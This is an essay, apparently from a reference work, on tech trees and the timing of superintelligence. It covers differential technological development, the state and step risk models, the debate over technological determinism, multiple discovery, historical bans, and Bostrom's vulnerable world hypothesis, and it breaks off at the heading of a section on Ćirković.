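# When to develop powerful AI, and how the order in which technologies become possible shapes the risk

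## What is a tech tree, and what does it mean to time a technology well?

A tech tree, or technology tree, is a diagram of which technologies depend on which. Each point is a technology, and an arrow from A to B means that somebody must have A before anybody can build B. People who study the risks of new technology, particularly artificial intelligence, use tech trees to think about timing. Some inventions are dangerous and others protect against danger. A tree usually allows technologies to be developed in several different orders, and the order can matter a good deal. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in almost every field, is especially hard to time. It might kill everyone, but it might also end many other threats to human life, so neither "as soon as possible" nor "as late as possible" is obviously the right time to develop it.

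The term "tech tree" comes from games. *Technology Trees* (Ghys 2012) traces the device to a 1980 board game called *Civilization* and to the 1991 video game *Sid Meier's Civilization*, in which players spend resources to research one technology, which opens up others. According to a story Étienne Fortier-Dubois tells in the magazine *Asterisk*, Meier based his tree on cursory research and meant to make a real one later, but the first version was so much fun that it stayed.

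A tech tree is technically a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each arrow points one way and following the arrows never leads back to the start. It isn't a true tree because a technology may have several prerequisites, whereas each branch of a tree grows from a single parent. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), drawing on W. Brian Arthur's work on how technologies evolve, describes the whole state of technology at a given time as such a graph. That graph includes scientific and engineering principles as well as devices, so a prerequisite can be a discovery or a machine.

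### What the model takes for granted

A tech tree treats technologies as separate things with dates, but real invention is more gradual. Fortier-Dubois has been mapping the actual history of technology, and his map had over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links when he described it. By his rules, a thing probably belongs on the map if it has its own Wikipedia page and gives people some new capability, and its default date is that of the first practical version. This works well enough for the light bulb (1879), but the light-emitting diode could be dated to 1927, when Oleg Losev had one working, 1962, when two American companies reinvented it, or 1968, when Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays. A forty-year range of defensible dates matters when an argument depends on which of two technologies comes first.

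The model also treats prerequisites as fixed, but an arrow in a tech tree can mean that one technology influenced another or that it was required for it. Many of Fortier-Dubois's links record influence. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen's "photographic revolver" of 1874, which inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's photographic gun, which probably inspired the movie camera from Edison's laboratory. This hardly shows that nobody could have built a movie camera in a world without revolvers. Weather forecasting, however, did need the telegraph or something equally fast, because older means of communication were slower than the weather. Only links of this second kind limit the order in which technologies can appear. Games blur the difference. Ghys traced the requirements for robotics in *Civilization IV* back through plastics, corporations and nationalism to mysticism. How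 far real technologies come in a fixed order is a separate empirical question.

Some technologies need all of their prerequisites, while others need only one of several. In *Civilization IV*, the compass requires both iron working and sailing, but rocketry requires either flight or artillery. A hypergraph can represent this difference, which a plain graph can't, because a single link in a hypergraph can connect a whole set of prerequisites to the technology they make possible.

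Another problem is that technologies can form loops. *Technology networks* (2017) examines links between classes of patents and looks for "autocatalytic sets", groups of classes in which more patenting in one leads to more patenting in another, and vice versa. A network with such a set contains a cycle, so it is not acyclic. Splitting each class into dated versions removes the loops. For example, engineers design this year's chips on computers that run on older chips. The acyclic assumption is therefore safe for particular inventions but not for labels as broad as "AI" or "biotechnology", which are the ones people argue about.

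The frontier is the set of technologies that nobody has built yet but whose prerequisites all exist. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) uses Stuart Kauffman's term for much the same thing, the "adjacent possible", and models how the number of distinct tools grows slowly for a very long time and then rises sharply, because every new tool can be combined with others. The frontier can also jump when inventors package several components as one, because anything that uses the package is then one step away instead of several. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) calls this process technological recursion. Inventors with few resources tend to work on what is near, so such a jump also redirects effort.

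Finally, the model supposes that speed depends on effort. More work on something at the frontier brings it sooner, but more work on something beyond the frontier achieves nothing until the prerequisites are there. In a game, a given amount of effort produces a fixed amount of progress. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, told Ghys that players need to know that a certain number of turns spent on gunpowder will lead to musketeers. Effort has no such guaranteed result outside a game, so it is more sensible to say that it changes the odds of having something by a given date, and changes them more in some places than in others. *Order in Innovation* (2023) proposes using these graphs to find bottlenecks, meaning steps that hold up everything after them. It also argues that a calendar of breakthroughs, which gives their dates but not their prerequisites, cannot show causes by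 itself.

### A tree with four technologies

Suppose a small tech tree has four technologies. D is dangerous, and S makes D harmless. P is a prerequisite of both, while Q is a prerequisite of S alone. For example, P could be a general advance in biology, D a new kind of weapon it makes possible, and S a defence that needs both P and a detector, Q.

Four items can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but only five are feasible here. D and S both need P, so the sequence must start with P or Q. If it starts with P, the only remaining constraint is that Q must precede S, which allows P D Q S, P Q D S and P Q S D. If it starts with Q, P must come next, and D and S can follow in either order, which allows Q P D S and Q P S D. S precedes D in two of the five orders, P Q S D and Q P S D.

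Protection comes first in two of the five orders, but its chance of coming first need not be two in five. That chance depends on how hard each technology is and how much effort goes into it, so the five orders need not be equally likely. The danger is greater when researchers reach P before Q, because D is then on the frontier at once while S has to wait until somebody finds Q. If they reach Q first, D stays out of reach until P arrives, which opens D and S at the same moment. Early work on Q therefore adds no danger and means S can be developed as soon as D can. Work on P is more ambiguous, since it brings both D and S nearer, and holding P back delays both.

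All this depends on having drawn the tree correctly. If D has a second route that was overlooked, so that either P or Q is enough to reach it, the number of feasible orders rises to six, and S still comes before D in only two. Speeding up Q for the sake of the defence may then also open the way to the weapon.

### Why "when" instead of "whether"

All five feasible orders end with all four technologies built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suspects that the real tree is like that too. His technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argues that leaving a capability unfunded only delays it, because people may reach it later by an indirect technological route,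 or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort will do.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that even endless effort could not produce it. Or people might continue research forever and never develop something they could have developed. Someone could also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, expecting research to stop before the work is complete.

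Five years later, Bostrom (2014) gave a looser version in the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*: unless civilization collapses, "all possible general useful technologies will be developed" eventually. If the world's governments permanently ended all research by agreement, but civilization otherwise carried on, this version would be false, while the 2009 version would not apply because its condition would not be met. The 2009 version is better because it allows for a decision to stop. It is also more plausible because it is about capabilities, not technologies. That makes it more worrying for anyone who hopes to prevent a danger by banning one device, since people may get the same capability from another.

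If the conjecture and its condition both hold, someone will eventually acquire the capability that D gives, so it is no longer worth asking whether anyone ever should. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom concluded that humanity must confront these dangers in any case and can really choose only their sequence. This goes further than the conjecture warrants, because the conjecture doesn't specify when D will arrive. It is equally true of a world that gets D in twenty years and one that gets D in two thousand, and the difference matters to the people who live in between. Bostrom is more careful in the 2009 paper, where he writes that the results may depend on the order of development, but also on the laws and customs around each technology, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

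The order in which technologies arrive can also affect whether research continues. Suppose the order is P D Q S, and D causes an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects. Research may then cease, and Q and S may never arrive. So even someone who is certain that continued research would eventually produce everything has reason to care what it produces first.

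### Hazard rates, state risks and step risks

To judge how much an order matters, one needs a way of counting risk over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Ordinary mortality is the familiar case. For healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the hazard of dying is about 0.05 to 0.08% a year. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t and p(t) for the chance of getting as far as t unharmed. Then

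dp/dt = −h(t) · p(t), which gives p(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If h is constant, p(t) is e^(−ht) and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h. A person whose hazard stayed at a young adult's 0.07% a year could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. People don't live that long because the hazard rises with age. Even a constant hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of disaster over a decade and a 63% chance over a century.

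A state risk accumulates for as long as the world, or a person, stays in a vulnerable condition. Bostrom's everyday example is untreated heart disease, where the chance of a fatal attack is small on any given day but adds up over time. People incur a step risk once, by making a particular transition. The same patient could have bypass surgery, when the chance of dying is much higher than on an ordinary day, and if all goes well, live many more years in better health. For humanity, the usual example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it.

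Some authors, including Binder (2021) in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, call a step risk a transition risk. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Binder's examples show that protective technologies can have step risks too. Certain biological capabilities might briefly raise the danger from disease before lowering it permanently, and a geoengineering project might end the risks of climate change or, if carried out badly, cause a catastrophe of its own.

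A step risk generally depends little on how long the transition lasts, but it can depend a great deal on how well people have prepared for it. Working slowly does not make a heart operation safe, but waiting a year for a better surgeon may make it safer, though the patient then lives with heart disease for another year. The rate at which waiting or work lowers a step risk is called safety progress.

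The EA Forum entry also suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are by far the larger share and are mostly step risks, while natural risks are mostly state risks. This seems too hasty, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and the danger from them grows with every year that people keep them. A technology like D can carry both kinds of risk, because something may go wrong when people first build it, and the world then remains exposed to it until S arrives.

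### Speed, order and delay

People who say that a technology should come "later" may mean different things, and the four-technology tree helps to distinguish them. In an example with invented numbers, a world completes one technology every ten years, in the order P, D, Q, S. Once D exists, it creates a hazard of 1% a year until S comes into use and removes the hazard entirely. The example leaves out any step risk from S itself.

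| What changes | D exists | S exists | S in use | Years exposed to D | Chance of catastrophe from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 20 | year 40 | year 40 | 20 | 18% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | year 10 | year 20 | year 20 | 10 | 9.5% |
| The order becomes P Q S D | year 40 | year 30 | year 30 | 0 | 0% |
| S waits five years before use | year 20 | year 40 | year 45 | 25 | 22% |

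Doubling the overall speed keeps the same order and halves the time the world spends exposed. It also halves the time in which anyone could make S safe, an effect the table leaves out. Putting the protection before the danger removes the exposure altogether without making technology as a whole any faster or slower. This is the aim of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. When the danger comes first, the length of the exposure depends on how long the protection takes to follow. P D Q S and P Q D S both put the danger before the protection, but if each step still takes ten years, the exposure lasts twenty years in P D Q S and ten in P Q D S.

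The delay in the last row is a different kind of choice because S already exists and its makers are holding it back. On these figures the delay looks like a mistake, since it raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and brings no benefit. It would make sense if S had a step risk of its own and five years of testing lowered that risk by enough. The launch of a superintelligence is the moment when people put it to full use. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, only a series of partial advances and deployments, but he keeps the single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see.

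One person can favour speed in one of these choices and delay in another. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone else could want slower progress towards AGI and no pause at the end, because they think nobody will manage to hold back a finished system. Both favour waiting at some point, but they disagree about nearly everything a government would have to do.

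## Do technologies arrive in a fixed order whatever people choose?

Anyone who recommends delaying a technology, speeding it up, or building protection against it first assumes that people have some control over when technologies arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have very little. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever it decides now. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which doesn't specify the order. If they are right, advice about the order of arrival is mostly useless.

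### The determinist case

The argument for a fixed order starts with the fact that some technologies depend on others, whatever people choose. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that invention follows soon after the prerequisites are in place, and their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones at the same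 patent office. Barnett and colleagues also infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a language model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Societies with no contact have arrived at many of the same technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had been developing apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, dyed cotton, currency, the number zero, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies. One explanation is that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

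The last premise is that government bans can hold back a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Barnett and colleagues place AI that replaces workers entirely in the second group. On their account, people can only hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it. They think people should hasten it, because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures.

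### What exactly is supposed to be fixed?

Someone who says the future of technology is "already written" could mean that any of four things is fixed. The technology tree is fixed if nature alone determines which technologies depend on which others. The order is fixed if the tree and economic incentives together leave only one sequence that people would actually follow. The dates are fixed if each technology arrives at about the same time whatever anyone does. Form and use are fixed if people everywhere end up with the same version of a technology and use it the same way.

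Hardly anyone disputes that technologies have fixed prerequisites. In *Technocalvinism*, a long reply to the essay published by the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago agrees that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution. But he objects that people at a given level of technology can still choose what to work on, and can develop better defenses without developing more powerful weapons. (Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to serve individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest.)

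A fixed tree of prerequisites still allows many possible orders of arrival. If two chains of five technologies each have a fixed internal order and don't depend on each other, they can be merged into a single sequence in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways without violating any prerequisite. A determinist therefore also has to argue that economic incentives determine which of these sequences occurs.

Barnett and colleagues concede more about timing than their title suggests. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and their advice to hasten automation makes sense only if effort changes when it arrives. Drago accuses them of inconsistency and compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. This seems unfair, because someone can be certain that a technology will arrive without knowing when, and can recruit engineers to make it arrive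 sooner.

Conceding that dates can move does weaken the case for a fixed order in another way, though. Suppose A would arrive at date *a* and B at a later date *b*, and B does not depend on A. Delaying A by more than *b* − *a* without delaying B would reverse the order. The order therefore stays fixed only where the gaps between technologies are large, or where whatever delays one technology delays its neighbours just as much. Whether the order is fixed depends largely on how closely dates follow prerequisites.

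### How common is simultaneous discovery?

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries, meaning discoveries that two or more people made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961. He concluded that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

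It is hard to disprove the claim that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that once somebody announces a discovery, the people best able to make it themselves tend to hear of it and stop trying. Any singleton, a discovery made only once, might therefore have been made again if it hadn't been announced. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, instead attributes many of the true singletons to accidents or experimental errors. If so, luck did a lot to determine when they were made.

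A list of multiples, however long, can't show how common they are, because nobody has counted the discoveries missing from it. The first four rows below come from studies that Clancy reviews. The last two come from Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Potter took about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia timeline of the most consequential ones and looked for rival efforts at each.

| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Share |
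|---|---|---|
| Research projects of academics in a 1966 survey | Somebody else gets there first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine | Two or more papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| 6.3 million US patents | The patent office has to decide between rival inventors | 0.02% |
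| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Any workable description, serious attempt or success by others | 55% |
| The same 190 inventions | A success or near-success by others | 38% |

The definitions differ, and Clancy thinks the 5.6% is too high because it includes authors who used their own new word twice. But differences in definition can't explain a range from 0.02% to 38%. Most of the difference probably comes from how important the work being counted was. Few people race to produce a typical patent, whereas Potter chose inventions because they changed the world. Evidence from structural biology supports this. Two economists, Hill and Stein, estimated how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, and found that more promising proteins drew more teams. The group of proteins with the most submissions had almost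 fifty times as many as the median group.

Clancy also works out what such rates imply when someone fails to make a discovery, using the same calculation as for hazard rates but with discovery in place of catastrophe. If the chance that someone else finds the idea is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody has found it after twenty years. At 10% a year, which is his guess for an important idea, the chance that nobody has found it drops to 12%. The average wait would be about forty years at 2.5% and ten years at 10%. On these numbers, the world would seldom lose an important idea because one person gave up on it, but might well get it a decade later.

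### Were the discoverers independent?

Potter tried to exclude cases in which one inventor had copied another, but found this difficult. Thomas Hancock seems to have started on his process for vulcanizing rubber only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Peter Durand apparently just patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food in England. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but it is unclear whether he took the idea from it. Where historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgment. The older lists are even less strict. Ogburn and Thomas counted the principle of hydrostatics as a multiple discovery because both Archimedes and Simon Stevin found it, though Stevin did so in 1608, more than 1,800 years later, and could have read Archimedes.

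Stricter rules would lower the 38%, but not to near zero. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, Julius Lilienfeld had already filed for a similar device in 1926. He almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of his day, so the case supports the determinists both because more than one person had the idea and because the device had to wait for its prerequisites.

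Simultaneous discovery shows that a particular inventor was replaceable, but even fully independent discoveries would not show that technologies arrive in a fixed order whatever people choose. Inventors who have never heard of each other may still read the same textbooks, buy the same materials and hope to sell to the same customers, and these shared conditions may have affected what they invented and when. If Bell had died young, somebody else would probably have produced a telephone within a few years, but it might have come later in a country where nobody was paying for better telegraphs.

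Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, but they describe invention as following almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist, and say little about attention, the condition that money, law and fashion can most easily change.

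Their GPT-4 example has the same weakness. A two-year gap is short, if the estimate is right. But so much computing power existed in 2020 only because people had been buying chips, and GPT-4 needed more than computing power. Drago mentions Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and the wealthy donors who backed OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now predict it much sooner than they did in 2020, but that could equally mean the earlier forecasts were wrong. The GPT-4 case shows only that developers who are already trying to build larger models will use new computing power soon after they can get it.

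### Societies that developed apart

The Aztecs and the Spanish had no common textbooks or customers, so comparing them avoids the problem of shared conditions. The comparison is good evidence that people facing similar problems often find similar solutions. Writing is another example, since people invented it separately three or four times.

Independent invention is much weaker evidence about the order in which technologies arrive than about whether they arrive. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things separate civilizations developed, but Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on small figurines and did not use them for transport. They had roads that would have suited carts, including a Maya causeway that ran almost straight for over sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows,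 and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them instead of harnessing them. Forests and steep ground may explain part of this, and llamas are not strong animals. Whatever the reason, Mesoamericans had the zero and never had carts, while people in Eurasia drove carts for more than two thousand years before anyone there wrote a zero.

Drago also gives examples of technologies that people lost. Greek craftsmen in the second century BC built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as intricate again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders went nearly two millennia without knowing how to make Roman concrete. While a player in a game keeps every technology they have researched, in history a prerequisite can disappear, and people then can't develop anything that depends on it until someone rediscovers it.

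Scientists were also partly cut off from each other in the twentieth century. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when scientists on each side had trouble getting the other's journals. The share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike with each year of the war. Some of this may reflect different wartime needs. The separation lasted longer in the Cold War, when Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up areas of mathematics in Moscow that Americans largely neglected. After the Iron Curtain fell, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

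Yet when Soviet mathematics reached the United States in bulk, American mathematicians did not start publishing noticeably more papers, or more highly cited ones. This fits Clancy's view that people would rediscover the main ideas of human knowledge in much the same form, though they might not rediscover the minor ones. He worries about ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people are looking for them.

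### Inventions that came late

Inventions don't always quickly follow their prerequisites. People could have made some of them centuries earlier, although fewer than one might think. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. Most could not have come much sooner. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest realistic date for an aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The exceptions included the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which were very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which were somewhat less so.

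The hourglass may have been invented more than a thousand years after it became possible. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and craftsmen in the Middle East learned to blow glass about 2,000 years ago. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois could find for his map of technology, he reports in Asterisk, is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. Older hourglasses may have existed and left no trace, but if they didn't, the simpler device came after the more complicated one.

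Crawford (2022) sensibly suggests that a late invention needs explaining only if the delay is unusually long after the invention became technically possible and had a market. Wheeled luggage long lacked a market. According to Quartz's *20 inventions that should have existed centuries earlier*, nobody invented it until 1970 because the people who bought luggage paid porters to carry it. Anaesthesia seems to have been late because people thought of pain as part of surgery. The hot-air balloon may not be late. People in China were apparently flying paper lanterns on the same principle before AD 200, and nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. But lifting a person takes a great deal of light, nearly airtight fabric, and cheap fabric of that kind could be the missing prerequisite.

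These cases limit the determinist claim about dates but don't overturn it. When many people want something and know that they want it, they tend to get it within a decade or two of when it becomes possible. Advanced AI clearly fits that description, but protective technologies may not. A safeguard that few people would pay for could go unbuilt for a long time, as the hourglass did, while the profitable danger it guards against arrives soon after it becomes possible. In the four-technology tree, the gap between D and S would then come from a lack of interest in S rather than a missing prerequisite.

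### What a map of past inventions can show

Fortier-Dubois's map can't settle whether the order was fixed, because it records only the sequence that happened, and we can't tell from that how many others were possible. The map has little more than one link per technology. If those links were the only constraints, an astronomical number of orders would be possible. But Fortier-Dubois says that many links are still missing, and some of those he has show only that one technology influenced another.

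The map also leaves out most of the evidence about multiples because, to keep it readable, he shows only the first invention of each thing, unless later ones had different consequences. He doesn't think anyone can extend the tree forward to find the next big technology. Someone could use a dataset like this to measure how long each technology was delayed, by counting the years between the appearance of its last prerequisite and its invention. They would have to decide whether each link was a true requirement, much as Potter did for the aeroplane and its engine.

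Until somebody does this, the evidence on order has to come from the evidence on dates. Marginal Revolution describes the Wright brothers as only just behind the earliest feasible date. Their delay of fifteen years is small by historical standards, but it is long enough to reverse the order of two technologies that become possible in the same generation, provided that neither depends on the other. The order looks more or less fixed over centuries, since no plausible funding decision would have produced the jet engine before the steam engine. But it does not look fixed between separate branches of technology over ten or twenty years, which is the timescale on which people argue about AI and its safeguards.

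### Have people ever held a technology back?

The premise about bans bears most directly on policy. Barnett and colleagues examine several cases of restraint and sort them by how much advantage the technology gave and how easily people could do without it.

They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States, but they say this was possible because nuclear power has substitutes. A country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas, or dam its rivers. The explanation also fits a fact they don't mention, which is that the US Navy has gone on building reactors for submarines, where nothing else works as well. Drago replies that substitutes have to be developed. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported them through years of losses. This doesn't refute the rule about substitutes, but it makes the rule much less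 fatalistic. If people can restrain a technology that has a good substitute, and can also create substitutes on purpose, then how far they can restrain it is partly up to them.

Nuclear weapons are the determinists' main example of a technology with no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Critics answer that there are far fewer warheads than at the Cold War peak and that no country has used one in war since 1945. Both sides are right, because states have so far restrained the use of nuclear weapons even though they failed to prevent countries from acquiring them.

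In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption by classing the software as a munition and promoting the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues compare this to Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing, and to Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which people defeated by smuggling the designs abroad.

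In all three cases, however, governments were trying to stop an existing technology from spreading, and copying something is usually easier than inventing it. The cases are therefore better evidence about containing a technology than about whether people can put off building it. Even the record on containment is mixed. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for several centuries, although anyone who learned the secret stood to make a fortune. But a finished AI model is much more like encryption software, which can be copied at no cost, than like silk-making, which involved live silkworms and practised skills.

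Human cloning is the case that concerns first development, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it appears to be a counterexample. They discount it because a clone takes decades to grow up and would give no country a quick advantage, and because only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. One reply is that the advantage could be very large if a country could produce thousands of people with the gifts of its best scientists. This is true, but those people would still take decades to grow up. A better reply is that a generation may be too short to prove that people can give up a technology forever, but somebody who wants time to make superintelligence safe would regard a delay of twenty-five years as an enormous success.

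Drago's more general complaint is that nothing could refute the rule. If people develop a technology, that shows it offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, either it wasn't decisive or it will be developed later. He also notes that the claim has narrowed from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages. His complaint has some merit. The rule could be tested by ranking technologies by their expected advantage before looking at which ones people had restrained, but neither side has done this. Even if the rule is unproven, AI is harder to restrain than cloning, because its benefits come quickly, it is useful in almost every industry, and any country that holds back can expect its rivals to carry on.

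Some critics argue that past attempts to control technology failed because societies were bad at acting together, and that humanity might succeed with institutions that improve coordination. But if better coordination takes a century to develop and advanced AI takes a decade or two, it will come too late to affect the choice of when to develop AI.

### The same technology in different forms

The claim that people will develop technologies "in roughly the same way" has the least support of all. According to Fortier-Dubois in Asterisk, people had cars with electric motors by 1881, four years before Karl Benz's first automobile. Yet for most of the following century, nearly everyone drove petrol cars. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was far less useful to them than it later was to Europeans, because Chinese printers had thousands of characters to cast and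 Europeans had a short alphabet. Nobody could have predicted how people would use either technology from the date it became possible.

People disagree about whether AI will take the form of machines that replace workers or machines that assist them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a person better tools to clean a room with building a robot that can clean it without a person. However good the tools are, someone has to be in the room to use them, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to be true of virtually every job, so that full automation eventually prevails because it is cheaper.

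Drago thinks assistants could stay competitive, especially in combination with powerful systems that work in a single field. His main argument is about learning curves. Solar panels became cheap because manufacturers made so many of them, and assistants might improve faster than automated workers because they have more potential buyers. He adds that the opportunity may not last, since people need incomes to buy assistants. But solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while anyone who uses an assistant to get work done must also pay the person it assists, and no learning curve removes that cost. Barnett and colleagues therefore have the better argument about which form is cheaper in the long run. Their argument doesn't settle which form comes first or how long it lasts. A few decades of working alongside machines would leave people much better placed to decide what the machines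 that replace them are allowed to do.

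## Can dangerous technologies be located before anyone reaches them?

To make sure a protective technology arrives before a dangerous one, people have to recognize the dangerous one while it is still out of reach. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from a model in which nobody can recognize it in advance. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. So far nobody has drawn a black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

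His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly confiscate all the metal, glass and batteries in the world, and a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

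Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are strongly illegal, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most people are fairly self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers it an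 open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The two general remedies he examines are far more effective policing, which might involve constant surveillance of everyone, and far stronger global governance. Both are drastic, but the urn helps to explain why he considers them. If nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it, a general defence has to work against dangerous technologies that nobody has identified.

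### What the urn leaves out

In the simplest urn model, each draw has the same small, independent chance *q* of being black, so the chance of surviving *n* draws is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. Tabarrok estimates in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) that people have made between 220 million and a billion draws so far, counting ideas as well as devices. Suppose the chance of surviving a billion draws was 50%, which implies a risk per draw below one in a billion. Tabarrok projects that in 200 years people could be inventing three billion things a year. That is three times the upper estimate for all of history so far, so the chance of surviving each year would be 0.5³, or about 12%.

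This result reflects the model's assumptions more than it predicts the future. The model treats an improved hinge and a new branch of physics as equally risky draws. It also leaves out three features of a tech tree: people can reach only what their existing technology allows, they usually have some idea what they are working towards, and one technology can change how dangerous another is.

Bostrom recognises this limitation and suggests changes to his urn metaphor. The balls could have textures that give clues to their colour. Strings could join some of them, so that pulling one out drags others along. The urn is presumably "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come out before others. With these changes, the urn is roughly a tech tree in which we can partly tell which technologies are dangerous before reaching them. Bostrom advises against working on laser isotope separation,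 for instance, because it could make weapons-grade uranium cheaper to produce.

Labelling individual technologies may still miss the danger, since the vulnerable world hypothesis is about a *set* of capabilities. In another of Bostrom's examples, somebody invents an easy way to track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Tracking destroys nothing by itself, but if each side could find and sink the other's submarines, whichever struck first might escape retaliation, and in a crisis both would be tempted to strike. A map of dangerous technologies would therefore have to mark combinations of inventions as well as individual ones, and there are vastly more combinations.

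### Ćirković's proposal to map the tree

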